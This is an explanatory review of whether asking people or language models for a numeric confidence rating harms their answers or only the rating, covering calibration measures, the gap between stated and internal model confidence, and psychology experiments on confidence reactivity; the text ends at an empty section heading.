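# Does asking for a numeric confidence make people and language models judge worse?

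## What it means for a confidence question to make judgment worse

A confidence question asks how likely an answer is to be right. Psychologists have asked people such questions for more than a century, taking replies as percentages, ratings or a choice between "definitely" and "maybe". Researchers and software developers now also ask them of language models, the programs behind chatbots. The reply is meant to tell a reader which answers to act on and which to check first. Readers who rely on it assume that asking doesn't change the answer, and that the reply reports a certainty that was already there. Experiments on people and models have cast doubt on both assumptions.

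Asking for a confidence level can make an answer worse, and it can separately produce a misleading number. Suppose a quiz player would name Canberra as the capital of Australia and, if she had to bet, would give herself about a 60% chance of being right. The quizmaster also asks how sure she is. If the question makes her doubt herself and switch to Sydney, it has made her answer worse. If she sticks with Canberra but says 95% because anything less feels feeble, her answer is as good as before, but the number misleads anyone who relies on it. If she says Canberra and 60%, asking has done no harm. The two problems have different remedies. If asking spoils answers, the quizmaster should ask later or not at all, but if it only produces bad numbers, he can keep the answers and discount the numbers.

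Studies of language models can also track internal likelihood, a measure of certainty that researchers compute from the model's output probabilities, or from repeated samples of its answers, without asking the model how sure it is. A model might pick option B with an internal likelihood of 0.62 and then write that it is 95% confident, which is its stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that stated confidence reflects both whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. Researchers can't read a person's probabilities this way, so studies of people mostly check the confidence rating against the facts.

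A model's stated confidence can be accurate even when it differs from the model's internal likelihood. For example, if the internal likelihood is 0.95 on a batch of questions and the model gets 70% of them right, a stated confidence of 70% matches its actual accuracy. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure agreement with the internal signal and agreement with the facts separately, and they warn that the internal signal is itself often miscalibrated. A report can be worse on either measure, so a claim of harm should specify which.

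### Scoring the number

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person marks answers 80%, four in five of them are right. Calibration is a property of the whole set of answers, so it can be perfect even when the confidence figures don't help identify which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that states 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time.

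That model lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

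Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins of similar stated confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. The result depends on where the bin boundaries are, and a model can bring it to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

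The Brier score works answer by answer. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and averages over all answers, so lower is better. If someone states the same confidence *c* on a set of answers of which a share *p* are right, the score comes to

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The left-hand term is the penalty for not knowing which answers are wrong. Stating the wrong number adds the right-hand term, which is zero only when *c* equals *p*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound for language models from the same two parts.

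Ten answers are enough to see how the measures come apart.

| Confidence stated | Right answers out of ten | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on every answer | 7 | 0.2725 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 87% on every answer | 7 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the right ones, 20% on the wrong ones | 7 | 0.019 | 0.13 | 1 |

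Someone who gets seven answers out of ten right and states 70% confidence on each has a Brier score of 0.21. If the confidence question inflates the stated figure to 95% without changing the answers, the score worsens by 0.0625. If it instead leads the person to lose one right answer but state an accurate 60%, the score worsens by only 0.03. The Brier score therefore penalizes the inflated figure about twice as much as the lost answer, though a patient or a pilot would not weigh them that way. Seven right answers at 87% also score 0.24, the same as six at 60%, so a rise from 0.21 to 0.24 doesn't show whether the answers or the stated confidence got worse. A person who gets only one answer right and states 10% throughout scores 0.09, better than anyone in the table who states one figure throughout, so accuracy has to be reported separately.

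The last row shows why expected calibration error should not be reported alone either. The confidence figures in that row are slightly too cautious, so their calibration error is worse than that of the flat 70%, but they are far more useful because they show which three answers are wrong. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore ask researchers to report a ranking measure such as AUROC as well.

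Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that four models' stated confidence had an expected calibration error between 0.16 and 0.27. When the researchers fitted a conversion from stated levels to observed accuracy, the error dropped to between 0.005 and 0.032. Discrimination was weak, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, and no conversion that keeps the ratings in the same order can improve it. An inflated number therefore does limited damage to a user who has a track record to correct it with. But if the question makes sure answers harder to tell from shaky ones, no such correction can restore the difference.

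### Ways of asking

A confidence question can come before the answer, with it or after it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared a prompt that asks a model only how confident it is that it would answer a question correctly, a prompt that asks only for the answer, and a prompt that asks for both.

Joint elicitation means asking for an answer and a confidence rating in the same response. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking for a score from 0 to 10 next to each answer. Separate elicitation means asking for the confidence rating later, once the answer is fixed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requested an integer from 0 to 100 in a fresh call to the model after it had answered. In a variant from *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), a separate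 pass reads the model's whole written reasoning and scores it.

Studies of people can also ask for an answer and a confidence rating together or separately. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) showed participants two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which had more. In the joint version, participants chose among four buttons, from "definitely left" to "definitely right". In the separate version, they chose left or right and then said whether they were "definitely" or "maybe" correct. Only the joint version lowered their accuracy.

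Whether a confidence question can change an answer depends on when it is asked. Once a model has answered, asking for its confidence in a later call can distort only the confidence report, unless the first prompt mentioned the coming question or the model is allowed to revise its answer. People remember earlier questions, which can affect their later answers. Double and Birney observe that a rating given after the fifth trial cannot affect the fifth decision, but the four earlier ratings can, and so can the expectation of having to give another. The answer may also influence the rating. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* moved the rating to a second step because participants might have confused their preference for a favoured option with confidence in it.

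The reply can be a number or a phrase. Phrases have to be converted to numbers before they can be scored, so the choice of conversion affects the measured calibration. Small differences in the question's wording also matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests whether ownership alone changes the stated confidence by asking about "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer", which the user has supplied, in another. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept 99 answers from each of two models fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words. The stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

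### Measuring a model without asking how sure it is

The most direct internal likelihood is token probability, the probability a model assigns to a token, or piece of text, as its next output. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to add up to one, and uses the rescaled probability of the letter the model chose. Longer answers have many tokens, each with its own probability. The product of these probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use their geometric mean instead.

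An answer's token probability depends on the text before it, so it may not reflect what the model "really" believes. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. A claim that stated confidence differs from token probability therefore means little unless readers know which prompt was used to measure the probability.

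A second approach shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the word "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines P(True) this way. The model is asked a question, but the measure comes from its output probabilities rather than from a number it writes. Meyer and colleagues, however, had no access to probabilities and used "P(True)" for a number the model reports in a second call, which is stated confidence.

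Researchers without access to a model's probabilities can ask it the same question several times and count how often the answer recurs. Meyer and colleagues drew three further answers per question and took the share that matched the original. Such agreement is evidence of consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong. All three extra answers matched the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

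Counting matching answers is unreliable when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy instead measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch arbitrary false statements. Zhang and colleagues sample five replies, have another model group those that mean the same, and use the replies' probabilities to compute the entropy over the groups. In a simplified version that counts each reply equally, five replies with one meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of three against two gives 0.67, and five different meanings give 1.61. Higher values mean lower certainty. Semantic entropy can rank answers by certainty, but it is not a probability, so a value of 0.67 cannot be equated with a stated confidence of "70%".

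### The comparison a claim of harm needs

None of these measures shows that asking for confidence had an effect. A person who rates her confidence and gets 70% right might have got 70% right anyway. To show that the question changed the answers, an experimenter needs to compare performance on the same task with and without it. Psychologists use the term reactivity for a change in performance caused by measuring it. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, call reactivity positive when performance improves and negative when it suffers, and they recommend running experiments both with and without the rating. Testing whether the question makes the reported confidence worse requires a different comparison, because there is no report without the question. Researchers can compare the reported confidence with outcomes, with a model's internal likelihood, or with the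 confidence reported when the question is asked another way.

A confidence question can make some people's judgment worse even when the group that was asked it scores the same on average as the group that wasn't. In one of Double and Birney's experiments with a reasoning test, self-confident participants did better when they rated their confidence in their answers and unconfident ones did worse, so the two groups' averages did not differ.

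The control must also differ only in leaving out the confidence question. In the dot task, the joint version had four buttons and the control had two, so the extra buttons might have made judgment worse. Double and Birney ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the buttons from that of the question, adding a delay so participants could decide before any buttons appeared.

Removing the confidence request from a model's prompt is an easy control to run, but a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so the test also needs to measure how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Chatterjee (2026) did both in *Darmok*, while building a system that solves British cryptic crosswords. He compared answers to 463 clues from two prompts that differed only in whether they asked for confidence, and he also ran one prompt twice unchanged. On clues that both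 runs completed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave the same answer with and without the confidence request 96.8% of the time. Two runs of the unchanged prompt agreed 96.7% of the time, so repetition alone would account for the small disagreement in the first comparison.

Repeating an unchanged prompt helps avoid blaming the confidence question for unrelated changes in accuracy. Between two sessions with the same prompt, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro over all clues changed by 3.46 percentage points because fewer calls timed out in the later session. Chatterjee also tried a prompt that asked only for the answer, and Gemini's accuracy on completed clues was 3.94 points lower than with the full prompt. Removing the confidence request while keeping the explanation made no such difference. Someone who compared only the full and answer-only prompts would have attributed almost four points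 to the confidence question when the difference came from the other instructions.

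## Three views of what a confidence question does

Running the same task with and without a confidence question can show that the question changed the results, but not why. Some researchers think the question disturbs the judgment it asks about. Others think that committing to a number makes people judge more carefully and lets others check their judgments. A third group, most of whom study language models, treat reporting the number as a separate step that can go wrong without affecting the judgment behind it.

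### Asking disturbs judgment

Many theories of decision-making hold that the mind works out its confidence automatically from the evidence it used to decide, so reporting that confidence should not make the decision worse. Double and Birney argue instead that deciding and rating one's confidence draw on partly different information. Someone judging which of two squares holds more dots needs only what she saw. To say how sure she is, she may also consider how well she has done so far, how similar decisions went in the past, and whether she is good at such tasks, none of which helps her compare the squares. If the confidence question arrives while she is still deciding, it draws her attention to these extra considerations, which compete with the information she needs.

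By the same reasoning, a confidence question can also help. In their review of reactivity, Double and Birney distinguish cues that come from doing the task, such as how quickly a solution came to mind, from beliefs people bring with them, such as "I have a bad memory". They expect performance to improve when the question draws attention to a cue relevant to the task, and to suffer when it draws attention to an irrelevant one. For example, a student predicting whether she will remember the pair "bread, butter" may notice how the words are related, which will help her recall them. But if a student working on a puzzle remembers that she has always been bad at puzzles, that doesn't help her solve it, and she may give up sooner. The wording matters too, because "How confident are you?" points more directly to a person's opinion of herself than "How likely is it that your answer is correct?"

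Double and Birney present this mechanism as an inference. They accept that the question might instead change how much weight people give to the same evidence.

Other researchers object to the number rather than to the question. They worry that people who think about uncertainty in words will make avoidable mistakes when they have to express it in numbers, a concern that *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, compares to one about speaking a second language. The psychologist Alf Zimmer made the fullest case for this view, which he developed in the 1980s. People said "probably" long before mathematicians devised probability theory in the seventeenth century, and they still mostly use words for uncertainty except when betting. *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (Zimmer, 2013) argues that words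 therefore take less mental effort than numbers. On this account, overloaded people fall back on rules of thumb, which produce biases when misapplied, so the easier format should give more accurate judgments, other things being equal.

Zimmer adds that asking for a number narrows what people think about. Someone forecasting an exchange rate as a percentage change will use information that is already numerical, such as economic growth, and may leave out the stability of the government. The request then harms the judgment as well as how it is reported, because the forecaster has used less of what she knows.

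Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, share Zimmer's premise but not his conclusion. They hold that beliefs about uncertainty are almost always vague, and that people narrow them to a single point only when a task requires it. In their model, a word such as "likely" covers a range of probabilities that fit it to different degrees. For one speaker, 70% might fit perfectly, 60% fairly well and 45% not at all. When she has to act on the word, she rules out the values that fit too poorly and picks one of the rest, favouring those that fit best. If people choose a confidence number in the same way, someone whose belief hasn't changed could say 65% one day and 75% the next, and neither number would show how wide the range was. But when Wallsten and Budescu reviewed comparisons of verbal and numeric judgments, including new versions of Zimmer's own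 tests, they found neither format systematically more accurate.

The psychologist Jonathan Schooler holds that words can also do damage. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) used the term "verbal overshadowing" for cases where describing something, such as a face, makes it harder to recognise. People have never put most of what they know about a face into words. Describing it creates a second, verbal record ("thin lips, dark hair"), which competes with the visual one when they later try to pick the face out. The visual memory may survive, but the witness relies on the description. Zimmer thinks people naturally judge in words, while Schooler thinks words can interfere, so they disagree about any single judgment. They could still each be right about different judgments, since a forecaster can weigh arguments in words but hardly anyone uses words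 to recognise a friend.

### Numbers discipline judgment

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan and told President Obama that this offered the best prospect for success. Friedman and colleagues point out that the best prospect available can still be a poor one. Obama had to decide whether the improvement justified sending the soldiers, and he couldn't judge that from McChrystal's phrase. If McChrystal had said the extra troops would raise the chance of success from 30% to 40%, he might have been wrong, but Obama could have weighed that gain against what the deployment would require.

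The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, is more concerned with what happens after a forecast is made. A forecaster who says that something "may" happen has also said that it may not, so no outcome can prove her wrong. Friedman and colleagues use the term "elastic redefinition" for reinterpreting a vague judgment to fit what happened. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from "may", so the forecaster never finds out that she is overconfident, and her employer never finds out which forecasters to listen to. If she says 90% and is right only 70% of the time, anyone can show her that she is overconfident. Friedman and colleagues note that people can learn from this kind of correction. In the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that Tetlock helped lead, an hour's training markedly reduced forecasters' overconfidence.

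Agreed definitions don't make words as checkable as numbers, because a definition agreed for one subject may not hold in another. When forecasting rain, US National Weather Service forecasters may use "chance" only for probabilities of 30% to 50%. But Wallsten and Budescu report that weather forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it described whether a twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it described a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot. Zimmer suggests working out what each person means by each phrase and then scoring the phrases. This is possible but laborious, and the meanings still shift from one subject to the next. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that people's interpretations agreed better with an official scheme when they saw a number, alone or beside a phrase, than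 when they saw the phrase alone.

Vague words also suit people who want to persuade. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that experts slant their words more than their numbers, and that an incentive to persuade makes people more likely to choose words over numbers.

Critics reply that a figure looks more scientific than the guess behind it, which makes readers more willing to act on weak evidence. Friedman and colleagues tested this claim, and the officials and members of the public in their experiment became more cautious when they saw numbers. The effect on the person who gives the number is harder to predict. She can no longer reinterpret her forecast later, so fear of blame may push her towards the middle of the scale. Or she may start from certainty and come down only to 95%, when "very likely" would have committed her to no more than about 80%. Wallsten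 and Budescu suggest that a forecaster can still avoid committing herself by answering 50%, since it is equally defensible whatever happens.

Friedman and colleagues still favour numbers despite finding that people were too certain when they used them, provided nobody claims that precision has no drawbacks. They argue that training may be able to correct a bias once researchers have identified it. This defence accepts some harm at first if later corrections outweigh it, and it depends on somebody eventually learning the right answers. It also concerns the reported confidence much more than the answer. The claim that naming a number makes people think harder at the time is separate and needs its own evidence.

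### The number is a separate report

Both arguments depend on the assumption that whoever gives the number consults the judgment first. That assumption is less safe for a language model, which writes "90%" one token at a time, like any other text. The number may not come from whatever made the model choose its answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, one that transmits only part of the information put into it. Suppose a model's internal likelihoods for three answers are 0.62, 0.81 and 0.97, and it writes "9 out of 10" each time. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell which answer the model found most likely. If the model writes 8, 9 and 10 instead, the scores preserve the order, but 8 out of 10 still overstates 0.62. Using more of the scale can therefore make the scores better for ranking answers while leaving them badly calibrated. On this view,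 the information is lost when the model turns its internal signal into a stated score, which fits the researchers' finding that removing the confidence question left the models' accuracy unchanged. They offer the lossy channel as an interpretation of their results and don't claim to know which part of a model's training causes the loss.

Miao and Ungar call the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for a direction, a weighted sum that rises and falls with some property. Miao and Ungar found one direction that tracks how likely the model is to answer correctly and another that tracks the confidence it states. The two are almost at right angles, so moving along one barely changes the other. They conclude that the model has usable information about its chances of being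 right but doesn't use it when it writes the number. If they are right, developers should connect the stated number to that information rather than train the model to estimate its chances better. But Miao and Ungar studied only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the two signals may not be separate in larger ones. The model also may not be able to use a signal that researchers can extract from it.

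The two accounts differ over where the number comes from. In the lossy-channel account, some of the model's internal certainty reaches the stated confidence, so the two should match at least loosely. In the readout-failure account, the number may come from something else and need not follow internal certainty at all. The researchers also mean different things by internal certainty. Zhang and colleagues use internal likelihoods, whereas Miao and Ungar trained a predictor to pick out questions that the model tends to get right, so a stated confidence could match one of these measures and not the other.

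Like Double and Birney, Miao and Ungar describe two tasks that compete, but the harm they propose is to the confidence report. They try to explain why reports get worse when a model solves a problem and rates its confidence together. Training gives models much practice at solving problems and very little at assessing themselves. When a model does both at once, they suggest, signs of effort may be mistaken for signs of engagement, which would raise its stated confidence on the questions it finds hardest.

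People may also perceive the odds well enough but introduce bias when they express them, as Zimmer himself concluded from one of his experiments. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people who use numbers are really more certain or only appear so because of the response scale.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on four questions. Some of the answers below go beyond what a view's supporters have written. For example, Schooler's argument is about description, and applying it to a judgment split into parts requires assuming that some knowledge has no parts anyone could name.

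| Question | If asking disturbs judgment | If numbers discipline judgment | If the number is a separate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does asking change the answer? | Yes, most of all during the decision. It can help or hurt, depending on where it directs attention. | Slightly for the better, if at all. The larger gains come later, through feedback. | No. Accuracy is the same with and without the question. |
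| Do numbers add error that words do not? | Yes, according to Zimmer. Wallsten and Budescu expect no consistent difference. | Perhaps at first, but scoring exposes the error and training can reduce it. | Both formats can misreport. Either loses distinctions if the model keeps repeating a few values. |
| Do words and parts lose information? | Yes, when the knowledge was never verbal or doesn't divide neatly. | Vague words do. Explicit parts bring hidden assumptions into the open. | The report loses it, but the judgment keeps it. |
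| Does the stated number track anything inside the model? | Less well when the model answers and rates itself at the same time. | It need not, so long as it matches the outcomes. | Loosely, on Zhang and colleagues' account. On Miao and Ungar's it may hardly do so, though the information is there. |

If accuracy changes when an experimenter adds only the confidence question, that would count against the view that the number is merely a report. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence for that view, because some people may have improved while others got worse. A single session without feedback can't test Tetlock's main claim, because forecasters have had no chance to learn from their scores.

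Loss of information is harder to distinguish from Schooler's account, because the original knowledge may survive in both. The two differ in what the person does next. If describing a face has disturbed a witness's judgment, she will pick the wrong man from a line-up, but if she only described him badly, she will still pick him out.

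## Whether rating confidence changes people's answers

Psychologists have given people the same task with and without confidence ratings, using dots, coloured shapes, puzzles and word lists. People make more mistakes when they must rate their confidence while still deciding. When they rate it after answering, accuracy usually stays about the same, and in some experiments it rises by one to three percentage points. On reasoning tests, ratings may help self-confident people and hurt unconfident ones, but there is less evidence for this.

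### Rating while deciding

Harm was clearest in the task in which Double and Birney flashed two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds. One square held 45 dots and the other 55, and the participants, psychology students working on their own computers, had unlimited time to answer. In the first experiment, 40 students alternated between blocks with two buttons, for left and right, and blocks with four buttons that combined side and confidence. "Definitely left" and "maybe left" both counted as "left", so admitting doubt carried no penalty. In the second experiment, another 40 students did both kinds of block, plus a third kind in which they chose a side and then rated their confidence.

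| Experiment | When students rated their confidence | Accuracy | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all | 78% | 1.17 s |
| 1 | With the answer | 75% | 1.55 s |
| 2 | Not at all | 79.2% | 1.41 s |
| 2 | After the answer | 79.8% | 1.41 s |
| 2 | With the answer | 71.3% | 1.70 s |

The three-point drop in the first experiment amounts to about three extra mistakes in 108 trials, and the drop of almost eight points in the second amounts to about six in 72. Every student worked under every condition, so the drops can't come from one condition having weaker students.

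Double and Birney measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. Each factor is the probability of the data if two conditions differ, divided by the probability of the data if they don't. For the drop in accuracy, the factor was 5.6 in the first experiment and over 100 in the second. For ratings given after the answer it was 0.20, so the data were five times as likely if those ratings made no difference. Double and Birney call that strong evidence of no effect, though most statisticians would call it moderate. They also didn't preregister the experiments, meaning they didn't publish their analysis plan in advance.

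*Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* describes three experiments in which participants gave a first answer and later a final one. Here too, rating confidence with the first answer generally lowered accuracy.

### Whether the extra buttons are to blame

In their third experiment, Double and Birney added a delay to test whether choosing among four buttons is simply harder than choosing between two. Half of the 80 students saw the buttons straight after the dots, and the other half saw them after 4.5 seconds of blank screen. The students who saw the buttons at once did worse with four than with two, but those who waited did not. If four buttons caused mistakes by themselves, both groups should have done worse with four. Double and Birney conclude that the harm comes from judging confidence and dots at the same time.

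The delay rules out one version of the objection, that people who already know their answer lose accuracy because they have to find it among four buttons. But four buttons could still interfere with a decision that is under way. A student who sees four labels right after the flash has to read them and choose one while holding on to a fading impression of the dots. The delay separated the decision from both reading the labels and judging confidence, so either overlap could have caused the mistakes.

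A better control would show four buttons at once that have nothing to do with confidence, such as a red and a blue button for each side, with a coloured signal to show the student which colour to press. If accuracy fell there too, the buttons would be the cause. The cause may not matter to someone designing a form, because an answer scale that mixes the choice with the confidence rating lowers accuracy either way. It matters more for theory, because the view that confidence questions disturb judgment is right only if thinking about confidence causes the harm.

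The third experiment also shows that expecting to rate one's confidence does little to reduce accuracy here. The students who waited could tell from their block that a confidence scale was coming, and they were not measurably less accurate.

### Rating after the answer

Rating confidence after answering can improve accuracy. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making*, asked 28 people in Beijing whether orange or blue filled more of a rectangle, and another 28 which of two circles held more dots. Each person judged 400 pictures. After answering, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 for half of the pictures, and for the other half they pressed whichever of the keys 1 to 4 the computer highlighted. Both conditions had the same interruption and the same kind of key press, but only the first required people to think about their confidence.

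When people rated their confidence, accuracy rose from 79% to 82% in the colour task and from 85% to 87% in the dot task. Typical response times also rose, from 1.52 to 1.74 seconds in the colour task and from 0.94 to 1.06 seconds in the dot task. The slowing is well supported, with Bayes factors of 510 and 159. The gains in accuracy are less certain, with Bayes factors just under 4.

Double and Birney's students gained nothing from rating their confidence after each answer. Double and Birney suggest that switching between blocks with and without ratings may have weakened the effect, but Li and colleagues' participants switched too. A more likely reason is that Li and colleagues left each picture on the screen until the participant answered, so anyone who hesitated could keep looking. Double and Birney showed their dots for only 160 milliseconds, so hesitating would have helped the students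 little. Li and colleagues also paid a bonus for every correct answer, which gave participants a reason to act on their doubts.

### How the drift-diffusion model separates caution from better evidence

Slower and more accurate answers could mean that people saw more clearly or that they waited longer before deciding. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model, a standard mathematical model of quick choices between two options.

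In the model, a person makes a decision by keeping a running total of noisy evidence. For example, someone might be judging whether the left or right circle holds more dots. She picks up evidence from moment to moment, some of it misleading. The total starts midway between two boundaries, one for "left" and one for "right", and each piece of evidence moves it towards the boundary for the side it favours. She chooses a side when the total reaches that side's boundary.

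The distance between the boundaries is the threshold, *a*, which sets how much evidence she needs before she commits herself. The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct boundary, and it depends on how good the evidence is. Taking in the picture and pressing the key add some non-decision time. If the amount of noise is fixed at 1, the model gives

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

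average decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−av)) / (1 + e^(−av))

Some made-up values show why response times are needed as well as accuracy.

| | Threshold | Drift rate | Accuracy | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1.4 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.42 s |
| More caution | 1.6 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.53 s |
| Poorer evidence | 1.4 | 0.8 | 75% | 0.44 s |

Raising the threshold makes answers slower and more accurate, because a short run of misleading evidence is less likely to bring the total to the wrong boundary. Lowering the drift rate makes answers slower and less accurate. A longer non-decision time makes answers slower without affecting accuracy. Researchers fit the model by finding the parameter values that best reproduce people's right and wrong answers and how long each took.

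Li and colleagues compared two explanations. If rating confidence is a second task that distracts from the first, it should lower the drift rate or lengthen the non-decision time. If it reminds people that they might be wrong, it should raise the threshold. The threshold rose by 0.26 in the colour task and 0.22 in the dot task. The drift rate changed by 0.02 and 0.03, and the non-decision time by 0.01 and 0.03, which could not be distinguished from no change.

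These results suggest that the people who rated their confidence collected more evidence but judged each moment's evidence no better than before. Telling them to take their time might have helped as much, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

*Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the colour task in a larger experiment, with 97 healthy participants and 94 patients who had major depression, all aged 14 to 25. Rating confidence raised the healthy group's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.9%. The patients' accuracy went from 71.1% to 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups slowed down and their thresholds rose.

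The model's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much of these gains caution explains. With the patients' average threshold and drift rate, it predicts a gain of 0.9 points, close to the 1.0 that Zhang and colleagues observed. The patients may therefore have gained a little from caution, like everyone else, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm it. For the healthy group, the higher threshold alone accounts for only 1.3 of the 2.9 points gained. The rest would have to come from a higher drift rate, meaning that these participants also used the evidence better.

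It is unclear whether rating confidence helps people see more clearly, because only one analysis supports that claim. Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's drift rate, the model's measure of this effect, and found that ratings raised the average in the healthy group. But they found no significant change when they compared the model's full range of plausible values for the group, and neither did Li and colleagues. There is more support for the claim that raters become more cautious, which now comes from three groups of healthy participants and one of patients.

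### Puzzles and self-confidence

People have more time to think about themselves during reasoning tests. Double and Birney most often used Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people see a grid of shapes with one missing and choose which of several pieces completes the pattern. In their first experiment, students had 20 minutes for 20 puzzles, and half of the students rated their confidence after each answer. Those who gave ratings solved more puzzles and took no longer.

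In the second experiment, with older adults, rating confidence affected confident and unconfident people differently, which the group averages had hidden. Double and Birney measured participants' reasoning ability and their confidence in it before the test, and the difference held even among people of similar ability. Caution doesn't easily explain this, because it should help anyone who has been answering too hastily, confident or not.

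Their review also describes a comparison of business managers who did and didn't rate their confidence. Those who did were better at easy puzzles but worse at difficult ones, and worse overall. But the two groups took part in separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

Double and Birney suspected that asking people how confident they are reminds them of their existing opinion of themselves, which would encourage confident people and discourage the rest. Psychologists call this priming. If priming is the cause, the word "confident" alone might produce the effect, even in a question about something else.

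Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, tested this by giving three groups 12 puzzles and asking each group a different question after each puzzle. One group rated how confident they were in their answer. A second looked at two coloured squares and rated how confident they were that the colours matched exactly. A third rated how closely the colours matched, without seeing the word "confident". All participants had predicted their scores beforehand.

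Average scores hardly differed, at 7.06 for people rating their own answers, 7.18 for people rating their confidence about the squares, and 6.88 for the third group. But predicted and actual scores were more strongly linked in the two groups that saw the word "confident". People who had predicted high scores did better in those groups than people in the third group who had also predicted high scores. Since the question about squares has nothing to do with the puzzles, Double and Birney concluded that the word had produced the effect and that people didn't need to reflect on their answers for it to occur.

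In a second experiment, Double and Birney compared "How confident are you that you answered the previous item correctly?" with "How likely is it that you answered the previous item correctly?" Among people who had predicted low scores, those who saw "confident" did worse than a control group that rated coloured squares. Those who saw "likely" did not differ significantly from the control group. Double and Birney therefore advise researchers to avoid the word "confident".

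The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks. Self-confidence had a statistically significant effect with one wording and not with the other, but the most important comparison is between the two effects, and they did not differ significantly. The results therefore don't show that the wordings work differently. The significant results were only just significant, with about 34 to 42 people in each group. The pattern also changed between experiments, with confident people doing better in the first and unconfident people doing worse in the second.

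Double and Birney excluded everyone who scored two or less out of 12, which removed 23 of 125 people from the first experiment and 41 of 162 from the second. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but if a confidence question made some people give up, the rule would also have removed the people the question hurt most.

### What happens to the ratings themselves

Changing "confident" to "likely" made the ratings less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Double and Birney measured this with a statistic called gamma, which compares pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, that received different ratings. A gamma of 1 means that the right answer always had the higher rating, and 0 means that it did so half the time. Gamma was 0.68 for "confident" and 0.44 for "likely", so the right answer had the higher rating in about 84% of such pairs with the first wording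 and 72% with the second.

Double and Birney take this as a sign that the word "confident" makes people's self-belief affect their performance more. People might also find it harder to judge how likely an answer is to be right. Either way, changing the wording to protect the answers may give worse information about which answers to trust.

Repeatedly rating their confidence can also make people worse at judging their overall performance. In an experiment that Double and Birney describe in their review, people who had rated each answer on a reasoning test estimated their total score less accurately than people who hadn't. Their estimates also stayed closer to the scores they had predicted before starting. The ratings seem to have kept their attention on what they already believed about themselves rather than on the test, which offered better information.

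In another experiment from the review, participants who rated their confidence did better on a reasoning test than those who didn't, but worse on a surprise quiz about its rules. The rules had been on the screen throughout the test, so nobody needed to memorise them. Double and Birney suggest that the ratings made people concentrate on getting each answer right rather than on learning how the task worked.

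### Experiments that found no effect

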